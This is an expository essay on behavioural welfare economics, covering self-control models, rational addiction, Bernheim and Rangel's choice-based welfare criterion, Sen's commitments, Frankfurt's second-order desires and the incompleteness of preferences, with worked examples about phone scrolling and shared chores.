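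Gul and Pesendorfer's main axiom is *set betweenness*, which requires only that a combination of two menus be no better than the better one and no worse than the worse one. For an ordinary consumer, adding a worse menu to a better one makes no difference, because she ignores the additions. Set betweenness excludes temptations that add up. For example, a person might be able to resist her phone or a bowl of chips but find an evening with both worse than an evening with either. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge such cases and set them aside to stay close to the standard model. In a reply accepted in 2008, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argue that the axiom rules out plausible forms of temptation, some of which may matter in practice.

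### A planner and a doer

Another group of models divides the person in two. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, complained that economists since Strotz had discussed precommitment without dealing directly with self-control. Their *planner* cares about the person's whole life, while a series of *doers* each care about the present. The planner can restrict a doer's options, for instance by locking savings away, or restrain the doer through willpower, which is unpleasant.

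Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, describes a later version in which each further bit of restraint is harder than the last. People also divide their money into mental accounts, such as income and savings, and feel a fixed loss of utility when they first draw on the next account. This explains why somebody who would never dip into her savings for a few dollars might take out a large sum. Shefrin argues that the evidence favours this approach, which he helped to invent, over one that models choice as a game between successive selves.

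*A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) also has a patient self who can restrain impatient ones by giving up some utility. The basic version of the model satisfies Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms, so a person's choices between menus may fit either two selves or one self who dislikes temptation equally well. Fudenberg and Levine would relax the axioms, partly because experiments show that people find temptation harder to resist when their minds are busy. In the scrolling example, a distracting day might raise the utility lost by resisting from 3 to 5. The woman would then scroll, even though she doesn't find the phone any more enjoyable or think better of scrolling.

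In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a user's forward-looking self knows that she will make some decisions on impulse once she starts browsing. She may therefore avoid a platform altogether, even though she would spend hours on it if she opened it.

### Rational addiction

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's "A Theory of Rational Addiction" (1988) explains heavy use without dividing the person into two selves. The person in their model discounts the future at a constant rate and takes full account of how her habit will affect her. A good is addictive if past use lowers her utility now and raises the benefit of using the good again.

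Suppose a woman is planning whether to scroll on each of two evenings. If she didn't scroll the night before, scrolling gives her a utility of 4 and abstaining gives 0. If she did, scrolling gives only 2, and abstaining gives −5 because she is restless without it. She didn't scroll the night before the first evening, so scrolling on both evenings gives her 6 in total, scrolling only on the second gives 4, never scrolling gives 0, and scrolling only on the first gives −1. She therefore scrolls on both. By the second evening, she enjoys it half as much and would be miserable without it, so an observer might well conclude that she has lost control. But she is following the best plan open to her and would pay nothing to have scrolling blocked.

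This theory predicts that if her phone will be away for repair on the second evening, she will leave it alone on the first, because scrolling on the first evening alone is worth −1 and not scrolling is worth 0. Smokers should likewise cut down when they learn that cigarettes will cost more next year. In 1994 Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman reported American data on smoking that fit this pattern. In 2001 Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi also found that smokers responded to price rises before they happened, but showed that present-biased smokers who look ahead would do so too. Similarly, with β at 0.9, scrolling on the first evening alone is worth 4 − 0.9 × 5 = −0.5, so she still leaves the phone alone. The smoking data therefore count against the idea that addicts ignore the future, but do not show that they are content with their habit.

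### Who would pay to lose an option?

Demand for commitment devices is better evidence of conflict. A rational addict never pays just to lose an option, because she could choose not to take it. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner wants commitment even though her preferences are consistent, contrary to Laibson's 1997 claim that only people with inconsistent preferences over time would choose it. To tell these cases apart, we need to know what each person expects to do if nobody blocks the phone.

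| | Pays to block scrolling she expects to do | Pays to block scrolling she expects to resist |
|---|---|---|
| Rational addiction | No | No |
| Present bias, naive | No | No |
| Present bias, sophisticated | Yes | No |
| Temptation, or planner and doer | Yes | Yes |

Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, suggest a test for temptation and self-control. A person chooses in advance among a small early reward, a larger later one, and the right to decide between them when the early reward is due. If she would rather commit to the later reward than keep the choice open, the early reward is a temptation. If she still picks the later reward when left free to choose, she is exercising self-control, which the β-δ model cannot represent. If she gives in, her behaviour may fit either the β-δ model or theirs. When the options are finite in number and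 involve no chance, their model can reproduce sophisticated present bias by making temptation too strong to resist.

A naive person and a rational addict have the same row in the table, so demand for commitment can't distinguish them, but comparing their plans with their actions can. On Monday, the naive woman says she will go to bed early on Tuesday, but then she scrolls instead. The rational addict says on Monday that she will scroll, and she does. If a person's plans keep failing in the same direction and no new information explains why, she probably isn't a rational addict.

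Real purchases are harder to interpret. Laibson reports that American households held $28.5 trillion in domestic assets at the end of 1994, and that over two-thirds of this was in assets that were hard to sell quickly, including houses and pensions. These assets restrain spending, but people also buy houses to live in and pensions for the tax relief. Weak demand for commitment is also ambiguous. Strotz thought it strange that people don't bind themselves more often, and he attributed this to uncertainty. A woman who knows she will scroll may still refuse a block if her sister might need to reach her that night. In 2002, Gul and Pesendorfer knew of few studies of the question, though in one of them many students chose to impose deadlines on their own coursework.

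### Which self is right?

Even if the tests settle how the woman with the phone will behave, somebody who wants to help her still has to decide whether Monday's −2 or Tuesday's 1 is the better guide to her welfare. O'Donoghue and Rabin admit that such comparisons are problematic in principle. They evaluate a person's welfare as she would from an imaginary earlier date, when she had nothing to decide and weighted all later periods equally. From that perspective, scrolling is worth −4 to the woman. O'Donoghue and Rabin reasonably call this the natural perspective in most situations, but the β-δ formula doesn't require it.

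Gul and Pesendorfer object that this separates welfare from choice. An economist could conclude that a cigarette tax benefits smokers who would vote against it, whereas in their own model such a vote would be evidence that the model was wrong. They say that a person with stable preferences is unambiguously better off when a temptation is removed. But they infer what is good for her from what she chooses before she is tempted, so they too give more weight to her calm choices than to those she makes under temptation.

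Strotz said more bluntly that consumer sovereignty, the principle that people's own choices should decide what they get, "has no meaning" here, because a person over time is in effect many people. He still suggested, on practical grounds, trusting people's plans for dates that are not close. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) present both sides of the dispute. Some would trust the earlier choice because distance protects it from lapses of self-control, while others would trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and overthink it from a distance. Bernheim and Rangel write that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy."

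Suppose that on Tuesday the woman stays out late with an old friend who is in town for one night. The dinner raises her utility by 6 that evening and lowers it by 10 on Wednesday, so she values it at −2 on Monday and at 1 during the dinner. Many people who favored her Monday judgment about the phone would favor her Tuesday judgment about the dinner, though the numbers are the same.

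## Deciding which choices count as evidence of welfare

A rule that uses only the woman's utilities has to treat her phone and her dinner alike. Bernheim and Rangel's rule does not rank the options in either case, because it ranks two options only when a person's choices between them are consistent. Economists can therefore keep using choices as their guide to welfare while accepting that people sometimes choose inconsistently.

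Bernheim and Rangel describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the set of options. The *ancillary condition* d is a feature of the setting that may affect what the person picks but that a planner acting for her would disregard, such as the time of choosing, the default option or the wording. An economist then settles on a *welfare-relevant domain*, the collection of choice situations from which he will take guidance. He may include every situation or leave out some that he distrusts. If C(X, d) is the set of options she is willing to pick in a situation, the *unambiguous choice relation* P* is

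x P* y if y is not in C(X, d) for any (X, d) in the domain where X contains both x and y.

x counts as better than y for a person if she never picks y when x is available. She doesn't have to pick x, since she may prefer a third option.

In the scrolling example, X contains scrolling and going to bed, and d is the day she decides. She picks bed on Monday and scrolling on Tuesday, so neither option ranks above the other. The economist could rank bed higher by excluding Tuesday's choice, or scrolling higher by excluding Monday's, but he can't tell from her choices which one to exclude.

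How often the rule fails to rank two options depends on how inconsistent she is. Suppose the amount she loses on Wednesday by scrolling can vary from the original 10 units. With β at 0.5, on Monday she rejects scrolling if the loss is more than 6, but on Tuesday she rejects it only if the loss is more than 12. The rule can rank the options when the loss is below 6, because she chooses scrolling on both days, or above 12, because she rejects it on both. Between 6 and 12 her choices conflict, so the rule can't rank them. With β at 0.9, this range shrinks to between 6 and about 6.7. Bernheim and Rangel prove more generally that their criterion approaches the standard one as people's inconsistencies get smaller.

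The relation P* also never forms a cycle. Suppose she unambiguously chose a over b, b over c, and c over a. If she were offered all three, she could not pick b because a is there, c because b is there, or a because c is there. But she has to pick something, so such a cycle is impossible. An economist can therefore always find at least one option in a finite set that no other option beats.

Bernheim and Rangel's rule can also be applied to amounts of money. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which students choosing between a coffee mug and cash valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it. If one person gave both answers, the rule would imply that getting the mug makes her better off if it costs her less than $3.12 and worse off if it costs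 her more than $7.12. At a price in between, such as $5, the rule would not determine whether she is better or worse off.

The undecided range can be much wider when people decide in stages. The sophisticated filmgoer used her ticket on the film worth 3, although she could have waited for the one worth 13. If she could have made a binding choice on the first Saturday, she would have picked the film worth 13. If both choices are in the domain, P* doesn't rank the film worth 13 above the film worth 3. Bernheim and Rangel consider leaving out choices made in stages, on the ground that a one-off binding choice reflects a single point of view. P* then ranks the film worth 13 above those worth 3 and 5. It still doesn't rank it above the film worth 8, because she would pick that one if she made a binding choice on the third Saturday.

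Economists also have to decide which features of a choice belong to the options in X and which belong in d. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature stays the same when a planner chooses on the person's behalf. A red car is red whoever picks it, so colour belongs to the option. "Scrolling, chosen by her on Tuesday" becomes a different option when a planner chooses, so the time of choosing belongs in d. If the time of choosing belonged to the option, the planner could learn nothing from her choices, because she would never have faced the options he faces. Bernheim and Rangel accept that other economists may classify features differently.

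### What Bernheim changed

In their joint paper, Bernheim and Rangel treated choices as guidance simply because they were choices, whether or not they reflected an underlying preference. By 2016, Bernheim still accepted P* but defended it differently. He argues that a person choosing for herself weighs up her life to pick what is best for her, and that a planner who wants to benefit her has the same task. He also gave up the premise that coherent, stable preferences govern her judgements.

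Bernheim distinguishes *direct judgements*, about things a person cares about for their own sake, from *indirect judgements*, about the means to those things. He defers to all of a person's direct judgements, but to her indirect ones only when she is correctly informed. Norma's choice of the yellow box was a poor indirect judgement because she misremembered what was inside, but there was nothing wrong with her direct judgement about which fruit she preferred.

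Economists often define mistakes as choices that go against a person's true preferences, and then identify those preferences by setting the mistakes aside, which is circular. Bernheim instead defines a mistake as a choice in which the person misunderstood her options or their results, given the information available to her, and would have picked another available option without the misunderstanding. Americans in London who look left and step in front of a bus meet both conditions.

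Bernheim applies the definition strictly. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that shoppers buy less when price tags include sales tax, and treated purchases under the ordinary tags as mistaken. Bernheim objects that the shoppers knew about the tax, as the researchers' survey showed. Perhaps the new tags made people think harder about giving money to the government, rather than correcting an error.

A study that Bernheim ran with Ambuehl and Lusardi comes closer to meeting his standard. They offered people pairs of assets that were worth the same, such as $10 growing at 6% a day for 15 days and a promise of $24 in 15 days. If someone would pay different amounts for the two and also fails a test on compound interest, we have good reason to disregard what they would pay for the first. A course on compound interest raised test scores and moved valuations in the direction that corrects a common error.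 But it did not make people better off overall, because they responded to its motivational rhetoric whether or not they had been making the error.

On this definition, neither of the scroller's choices is a mistake if she knows what she will lose. If she thinks she has been on her phone for ten minutes when it has been an hour, and would have stopped had she known, then Tuesday's choice doesn't count and the remaining evidence favors going to bed. But she might know the time, disapprove of what she is doing and carry on. Many people would call that a failure, and Bernheim's two conditions don't cover it. He and Rangel did suggest, in a footnote to their paper, that impairments that stop people from doing what they want might be relevant too.

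Bernheim also proves that P* is the only relation that meets three requirements. It must have no cycles, it must rank x above y if the person never picks y when x is available, and it must never rank another available option above one she picks within the domain. A relation that ranked x above y although she sometimes picks y when x is available would break the third requirement, and one that failed to rank x above y although she never picks y when x is available would break the second. So people who accept the requirements can disagree about welfare only if they disagree about which choices belong in the domain or how to describe them.

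### Other ways to correct a choice

One family of rules that decides more cases replaces a person's actual preferences with *informed* or *laundered* ones. John Harsanyi wanted to count the preferences a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. He also excluded antisocial preferences, such as those from malice or envy. Richard Brandt asked which desires would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant information. Robert Goodin's "Laundering Preferences" (1986) defends filtering people's preferences before they count in public decisions, instead of relying only on rights that block certain outcomes.

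Information can change what a person cares about as well as correct her errors. In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2020) imagines having all publicly available information. She might then not want to read or learn anything, but that wouldn't show that she has no interest in learning now. Bernheim's definition avoids this problem because it corrects Norma's beliefs about the boxes without relying on what she would want if she knew everything.

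Daniel Kahneman proposed assessing welfare without relying on preferences. He distinguished *decision utility*, the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, from *experienced utility*, how good or bad it feels moment by moment. In a 1993 experiment, he and his colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds in one trial, and in another for the same 60 seconds plus 30 more while the water warmed by one degree. The longer trial involved more total pain, yet about two-thirds of the participants chose to repeat it, apparently because they remembered the pain at its peak and at the end and largely ignored how long it lasted.

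If welfare is the sum of these moments, those participants chose badly. Bernheim could agree if they had misremembered how much the longer trial hurt. But if they remembered it accurately and cared about ending with milder pain, he would defer to their choice.

Bernheim doubts that people have a single running sensation of well-being to report. He might be troubled by a financial setback, pleased by a good wine and irritated by a mosquito bite, without any overall feeling that combines them. Ratings are also hard to interpret. Patients with a colostomy report being about as happy as other people, but would often pay large sums to reverse the operation, so they may have changed what they mean by a middling score. Even an accurate record of how a person felt at every moment wouldn't show how they weigh today against next year. Bernheim still finds reports of well-being useful for predicting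 what people would choose if they understood the results, particularly in matters like oil spills, where individuals make no real choices that economists could observe.

The *long-run criterion*, proposed specifically for present-biased people, sets β to 1 and discounts the future by δ alone. O'Donoghue and Rabin used it to conclude that scrolling is worth −4 to the woman. But dinner with her old friend is also worth −4 on this criterion, so she should have stayed at home. Bernheim raises a similar worry, suggesting that economists who favour the long run may be successful workaholics who think everyone should be more like them. He accepts that addiction is different, because there is evidence that drugs disrupt the brain's system for forecasting rewards.

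### Is there a rational agent inside?

Infante and colleagues think that many of these economists share a deeper mistake. They object to attempts to reconstruct what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning, which they call *preference purification*, following the philosopher Daniel Hausman.

1. People's choices often vary with features of the setting that have little or no bearing on their interests.
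2. Purifiers treat this variation as error and look for the preferences that the person would have acted on had nothing distorted her reasoning.
3. Such preferences can guide the planner only if her undistorted reasoning would lead to one consistent ranking. Purifiers are therefore picturing a rational agent inside her, trapped in a psychological shell that interferes with its choices.
4. Psychologists can explain what people choose without supposing that there is any such agent.
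5. So there is no reason to believe that a purified ranking exists for the planner to find.

An experiment by Read and van Leeuwen illustrates the problem. Workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to choose something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, over something healthy, such as an apple, if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were likely to be hungry, than if they chose after lunch. This was true even when the snack would arrive at the same time of day. Hunger draws people's attention to whatever will satisfy it. But attention explains the choice of an apple as well as the choice of a Mars bar, so it doesn't show which one the worker would have chosen without interference.

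Infante and colleagues allow that some corrections are uncontroversial. If two suppliers sell exactly the same electricity and a customer picks the more expensive one because the tariffs are confusing, it is reasonable to call that a mistake. But we can rank tariffs by price without asking the customer anything, and there is no such ranking of apples and Mars bars.

Hausman agrees that there is no inner agent but denies that purifying preferences requires one. An economist could define the worker's purified preferences as those she would have if her attitudes were consistent, without making any claim about her mental processes. But this definition doesn't settle whether she prefers the apple or the Mars bar, because always choosing either one would be consistent.

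Work by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic suggests that there may be no ranking of preferences to recover. In 1971 they asked people to choose between two bets in each of several pairs. In one pair, the first bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the second offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Many people chose the first but, when asked to price each bet separately, put a higher price on the second. Gamblers playing for real money in a Las Vegas casino did the same. People seem to have focused more on the odds when choosing and on the size of the prize when naming a price. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using a method that depends on the question.

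Constructed preferences need not be arbitrary. People can prefer $16 to $4 without consulting a stored ranking, and a person who weighs things up in much the same way each time will choose consistently. Bernheim finds the view that people construct their preferences more convincing than the idea that they have true preferences in their heads, so he expects some choices to conflict even after economists have removed every mistake.

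### Ranking opportunities instead

In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Robert Sugden responds by ranking the sets of options people choose from instead of the things they choose. As Thoma explains, his *opportunity criterion* counts a person as better off whenever she gains options and loses none. By this criterion, the worker who can have an apple or a Mars bar is better off than one who can have only an apple, whichever she picks and whatever the time of day. Sugden addresses his recommendations to citizens instead of a planner, and argues that each citizen can see that having more options is in her continuing interest.

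The criterion does not require consistent preferences, but it leaves many sets of options unranked. For example, it does not rank a set that contains only an apple against one that contains only a Mars bar. It also counts blocking the scroller's phone on Tuesday as a loss, even if she would have paid for the block on Monday, though it would count offering her the block as a gain. A student who gains access to TikTok along with everyone else gets a new option but loses the option of living on a campus without it. If we count that lost option, neither set contains the other, so the criterion does not rank them, even though many of the TikTok users in the study by Bursztyn and colleagues would have paid for the campus without TikTok.

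Sugden groups Bernheim and Rangel with the purifiers because their relation, P*, ranks only those pairs of options on which a person's choices don't depend on context. He asks why welfare should be independent of context when choices are not. Thoma replies that P* need not represent a hidden preference. On her account, what matters is a person's *direct desires* about features of the options, such as taste, health and cost, which the person combines at the moment of choice. If someone picks the apple after lunch and the Mars bar in the afternoon without misunderstanding anything, each choice may be a permissible way to combine desires that are too vague to determine a single choice. If the person picks the apple in every context, their desires probably do determine the choice.

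This is a good answer to the charge that Bernheim and Rangel rely on an inner rational agent, because it works even if perfectly rational people would disagree with themselves from one context to the next. It fits some conflicts less well. A woman who scrolls while wishing she would stop doesn't seem to be resolving a vague desire. Thoma also questions why economists should override people's mistakes about means if they defer to people who are wrong about what is ultimately good for them.

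### Does every rule need a judgement from outside?

Edelman and colleagues claim that any rule for sorting preferences relies on a view of what is good for people that doesn't come from the preferences themselves. Each of the rules above does rely on something other than the person's choices.

| Rule | Verdict on scrolling, if she knows what she will lose | What her choices don't supply |
|---|---|---|
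| Informed or laundered preferences | Depends on what she would want once informed | Which facts and states of mind count, and which desires to exclude |
| Experienced utility | Against, if the 6 and the 10 measure feelings | That welfare is the sum of feelings |
| Long-run criterion | Against | That she judges better from a distance |
| Unambiguous choice | None | Which situations to trust, and what counts as part of an option |
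| Opportunity | None, but she should be free to choose | That more options are better, and what counts as an option |

Bernheim and Rangel explain why the woman cannot settle this by choosing which of her choices should count. She would have to make that choice on Monday or earlier, when she is still at a distance from the temptation, and the dispute is about whether to trust choices made at a distance. A choice about that choice would raise the same question again, without end.

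But a judgement from outside is not always a thick one. To set aside Norma's choice of the yellow box, an economist needs to know what she believed and to accept that her own aims are what count. Accepting this is a value judgement, but it doesn't require a view about whether bananas are good for her. Harsanyi's exclusion of malice does require a view about which desires deserve respect, and the long-run criterion requires one about how to live. The claim is therefore right that choices alone can't determine which choices are evidence of welfare, but it is too strong if it means that every rule contains a substantial account of the good life.

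Bernheim and Rangel's willingness to leave cases undecided is a partial answer. By keeping both Monday's and Tuesday's choices, they avoid favouring either her plans or her enjoyment of the moment. But whoever sets her phone's defaults has to decide whether it locks at night. Bernheim and Rangel show that when the options stay the same and only the ancillary condition changes, the effect on welfare is always ambiguous if both conditions are in the domain. So their rule can't recommend one framing over another unless somebody first excludes some choices.

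The decision about which choices to count sometimes matters less than one would expect. Bernheim and two colleagues studied the default contribution rate in American workplace pensions, where workers act as though changing the default takes enormous effort. The best default depended only slightly on which choices the researchers counted, even when this affected whether they counted that effort in full, because the workers who do change the default are mostly those who act as though it takes little effort.

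The rule of leaving conflicts undecided doesn't help when a person's choices agree but don't aim at her own welfare. Suppose Sen's polite guest would enjoy the large slice of cake most but never takes it when there is a smaller one. The small and medium slices then both unambiguously beat the large one. A host who followed the rule would serve her the small or medium slice, although nobody could think her greedy for eating what he put on her plate. Bernheim would let economists ask people what they care about before deciding how to describe the options. If the host asked, he might learn that she was only being polite.

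## Commitments, second-order preferences and values that resist a single scale

An economist could make the same mistake with anybody's choices as the host who serves the polite guest a small slice. Economists often use a single ranking to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her view of what she ought to do, and what she actually does. Sen (1977) argues in *Rational Fools* that these can all differ. Somebody who did not distinguish between them would be consistent but "close to being a social moron" (quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments*).

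Sen begins with Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881 that the first principle of economics is that self-interest alone moves every agent. Edgeworth did not believe this of people in general, but he thought it was roughly true in war and trade. Later economists made the principle true by definition by inferring utility from choices. Anyone who chooses consistently then maximises "her own utility", whether she is an egoist, an altruist or a militant who lives for her class. Sen calls this an evasion and notes that Joseph Butler was already arguing against it in the 1720s.

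### Sympathy and commitment

Sen distinguishes two ways that concern for others can motivate someone. If hearing about torture makes a woman ill, she feels *sympathy*, because other people's suffering lowers her own welfare. If she feels no worse but thinks that torture is wrong and is ready to act against it, she has a *commitment*. Sen considers sympathetic action egoistic in one sense, since the woman may feel better once she has helped. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen’s concept of sympathy*, points out that her only aim may be to end the suffering, and that feeling better may be a side effect.

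In the simplest definition, a person acts from commitment when she chooses something she believes will leave her worse off than another available option would. But people can also act on principle when doing so is best for them, so Sen also counts cases in which the person would have made the same choice even if it had stopped being best for her. Peacock concludes that the person's reason for acting distinguishes commitment, not how much welfare she expects. A campaigner who finds torture both sickening and wrong could test her motive by asking whether she would keep campaigning if a pill took away the nausea.

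In Sen's other example, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains that this is unfair, the second asks which he would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, the reply is good, because his friend's pleasure in the large apple would have made up for losing it. His anger suggests that he would have taken the small apple on principle, and would have minded not getting the large one. The example is not conclusive. Peacock treats the boy as following a norm, and discusses Geoffrey Brennan's doubts that the story illustrates commitment at all. The boy might also have wanted credit for his manners, which would make his motive ordinary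 self-interest.

The distinction affects what willingness to pay can measure. Suppose two people would each give $50 to save a wetland that neither will ever visit. One would be miserable if developers drained it. The other would feel much the same as before, but thinks draining it would be wrong. An economist who adds up what people would pay records a $50 benefit to each of them. The second person gets no such benefit, because after paying she is $50 poorer and no happier. Her offer may still be good evidence of what she thinks the government ought to do.

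### Rankings of rankings

John Harsanyi had already given each person two rankings, one for her own preferences and one for her ethical ones. *Amartya Sen's commitments* explains that this leaves open what she should do when the two conflict. Sen proposes that she can also rank the rankings themselves, and he applies this idea to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off than they could have been.

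Suppose Carla and Dev share a flat, and each decides every week whether to clean. The table gives three rankings that Carla might act on, with 4 as the best outcome. The numbers in the first row are also the amounts of welfare she gets.

| Carla's ranking | Both clean | Only Dev cleans | Neither cleans | Only Carla cleans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Assurance | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
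| Other-regarding | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Dev is in the same position as Carla. If both act on the welfare ranking, neither cleans, because each is better off by 1 not cleaning, whatever the other does. They get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both cleaned. On the assurance ranking, Carla cleans if she expects Dev to, so if both act on it and trust each other, both clean. On the other-regarding ranking, she cleans whatever she expects him to do. In both of these cases they get 3 each, which is more welfare than they get by acting on the welfare ranking.

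A moral code could place the other-regarding ranking first, the assurance ranking second and the welfare ranking last. This contains more information than an instruction to clean. If Carla can't bring herself to clean while Dev does nothing, she can still see that cleaning when he does is better than never cleaning. She also doesn't have to come to like cleaning. When Dev cleans, skipping her turn would still raise her welfare from 3 to 4, and she gives up that gain.

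None of this proves that cleaning is in Carla's interest. If she acts on the other-regarding ranking while Dev acts on his own welfare, she gets 1, the worst possible result. Sen can describe how a person with principles might think, but he hasn't derived those principles from self-interest.

A person can also prefer another ranking to her own without acting on it. Someone who says "I wish I liked vegetarian foods more" places the vegetarian's ranking of dishes above her own. She may still order the lamb, or she may order the vegetarian dish and not enjoy it. Her *second-order preference*, a preference about which preferences to have or act on, is the same in both cases, so what she orders doesn't reveal it. Sen accepted that observing choices therefore will not supply the evidence for commitment, and that researchers must also rely on introspection and discussion.

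### Can one ranking absorb a commitment?

In *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, Peter and Schmid (2005) introduce replies to Sen by the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Philip Pettit. Both accept that commitment matters and that economists have neglected it, but they maintain that rational choice theory can accommodate it.

Hausman thinks economists should use "preference" for a ranking of options that takes everything into account. Carla's principles are among the things she takes into account, so if they lead her to rank a flat that both have cleaned above one that only Dev has cleaned, that ranking is her preference, and the assurance row is her utility function. In *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference* (2005), Hausman argues that keeping to one conception of preference and studying the many factors that shape it would serve Sen's own aims better than recognising several kinds.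 He does not want to go back to reading preferences off choices, which he still calls completely untenable in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023). Erik Angner had already argued in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) that preferences in economics don't need an explicit definition of this kind, though he credited Hausman with a useful model of the theory.

Pettit's reply depends on two senses of "desire". A person may do her duty without feeling any desire to, but in a broader sense she must want to do it, since otherwise nothing would explain why she acts. He objects most strongly to a claim that Sen added in 1985, that a committed person's choices may not reflect her own goals at all. Sen illustrates it in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) with an airline passenger who enjoys the sun through the window but lowers the shade when his neighbour asks, so that the neighbour can play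 a silly computer game. The passenger has no wish to promote the game. Pettit could say that the passenger's goal is to be accommodating. Sen could reply that following a rule of decent behaviour isn't the same as having such a goal, and it is hard to think of a choice that would show which of them is right. Hans Bernhard Schmid defends Sen by appealing to goals that belong to a group. When Carla cleans, she may be doing her part in keeping *their* flat clean, which is neither her private goal nor Dev's.

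Hausman seems right that a utility function can represent a committed person, and anyone who only wants to predict whether Carla will clean needs nothing more. But the ranking then no longer measures her welfare. The assurance row ranks the week when both clean above the week when only Dev does, although Carla is better off when only Dev cleans. An economist who accepts Hausman's definition has to find out separately how much of the ranking concerns Carla's own good, which was most of what Sen asked for. Her reasons also matter in new cases, as Ana's and Ben's did when the second bowl of chips came out. If Dev breaks his leg and can't clean, the assurance row implies that Carla will stop too, but if she cleans out of fairness, she will more likely do his share.

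### Two addicts who behave alike

Sen's rankings of rankings closely resemble an idea from the philosophy of free will. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, calls a desire to have or not have some other desire a *second-order desire*. He reserves *second-order volition* for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. He illustrates the difference with a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a desire for the drug, to learn what their craving is like, but does not want to take it.

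Frankfurt then compares people with the same addiction. The unwilling addict craves the drug but also wants to stay off it, and he wants to act on the second desire. The craving moves him to take the drug anyway. The willing addict craves it just as much and is glad to. An observer with a record of their doses could not tell them apart. If the craving began to fade, the unwilling addict would be relieved, but the willing addict, according to *Frankfurt's Theory*, would do whatever it took to get it back. Frankfurt also describes a third addict, a *wanton*, who has desires but no second-order volitions and doesn't care which desire he acts on.

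A second-order volition is only another desire, and the philosopher Gary Watson asked in 1975 why it should have any special authority. His question challenges a conclusion many people would draw, that a friend should hide the unwilling addict's supply and leave the willing addict's alone. Adding a third level, on which the unwilling addict approves of his disapproval, leads to the same regress as letting a person choose which of her choices should count. We also can't learn from a desire's level why he wants to stop. He may be afraid for his children or tired of the expense, or he may have picked up the wish from a poster.

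Charles Taylor, in "Responsibility for Self" and later essays, agrees with Frankfurt that people evaluate their own desires, but distinguishes two ways they do so. In *weak evaluation*, a person picks what she wants more. Taylor's example is someone choosing between a holiday in the north and one in the south. She sees nothing wrong with wanting either, and would take both if she had the time and money. In *strong evaluation*, she judges the desire itself as noble or base, brave or cowardly. A soldier might be tempted to run away but think it would be cowardly. No change in his circumstances would let him have everything he wants, because having the courage to stay includes refusing to run.

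The same conflict can take either form. One guest wants to leave the chips alone because of her cholesterol, and another because she finds it degrading to be unable to stop. A drug that cancelled the effect on cholesterol would end the first guest's conflict but not the second's. Taylor's account is thick where Frankfurt's is not, since it includes the terms in which a person judges her desires as well as the verdict. (Some AI researchers have since built methods on it.)

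### Valuing in different ways

Elizabeth Anderson applies a similar thought to goods instead of desires. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), she argues that people value things in different ways as well as to different degrees. We use a tool, admire a painting, respect a colleague and love a child, and each way of valuing has its own standards of treatment. Somebody who owns two equally good hammers would readily exchange one for a third, but a parent who loves two children equally would not accept a third child in exchange for one of them.

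The price a person refuses for an object doesn't show whether money could replace it. She might refuse $1,000 for her grandmother's camera, and also for a professional camera that cost $1,200. If the professional camera is stolen, an insurance cheque for $1,200 fully compensates her, but no cheque, however large, would replace what she cared about in the heirloom. Similarly, the European students who wanted €536 to give up WhatsApp for a month may have been putting a price on a handy tool, or some of them may have felt that taking money to ignore their families would be disloyal.

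People often trade such goods. A father who takes a job in another city accepts more money and less time with his daughter, and one could calculate a rate of exchange from that. Anderson can accept that he made the trade, but she argues that it doesn't show that he values his daughter in the way he values money, or that he would sell an hour with her at the same rate. He may have moved to pay for her schooling. The rate depends on what the trade meant to him, so we can't safely apply it to a trade that would mean something else.

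### When neither option is better

Someone who values two things in different ways may, when she has to choose, neither prefer one to the other nor be indifferent between them. The standard theory excludes this by assuming *completeness*: for any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list this among the assumptions that come with using utility functions in AI.

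The *small-improvement argument* is the main reason to doubt it. Suppose a student can become a lawyer or a clarinettist and, after long thought, considers neither career better for her. A utility function must then give them the same number, because otherwise it would rank one above the other:

u(law) = u(clarinet).

Now the law firm offers another $1,000 a year. She certainly prefers the law job with the raise to the same job without it, so

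u(law with raise) > u(law) = u(clarinet).

Suppose a woman considers neither a career in law nor one as a clarinetist better than the other. If she valued them equally, an extra $1,000 for choosing law should make her prefer it, yet she still considers neither career better. No single utility function can represent her preferences, because no three numbers for the clarinet, law, and law with the extra $1,000 fit what she thinks. Her attitude also differs from ordinary indifference, since someone indifferent between two identical $20 notes will take whichever comes with an extra cent.

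A defender of completeness can say that one of the careers is better and the person choosing just doesn't know which. This is plausible for careers, which involve so much uncertainty. The philosopher Ruth Chang answers with a case that involves less ignorance, because it concerns only which of two drinks a person finds tastier, and she is the authority on what she likes. After tasting a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, she may find neither tastier, and still find neither tastier when the coffee is slightly more fragrant.

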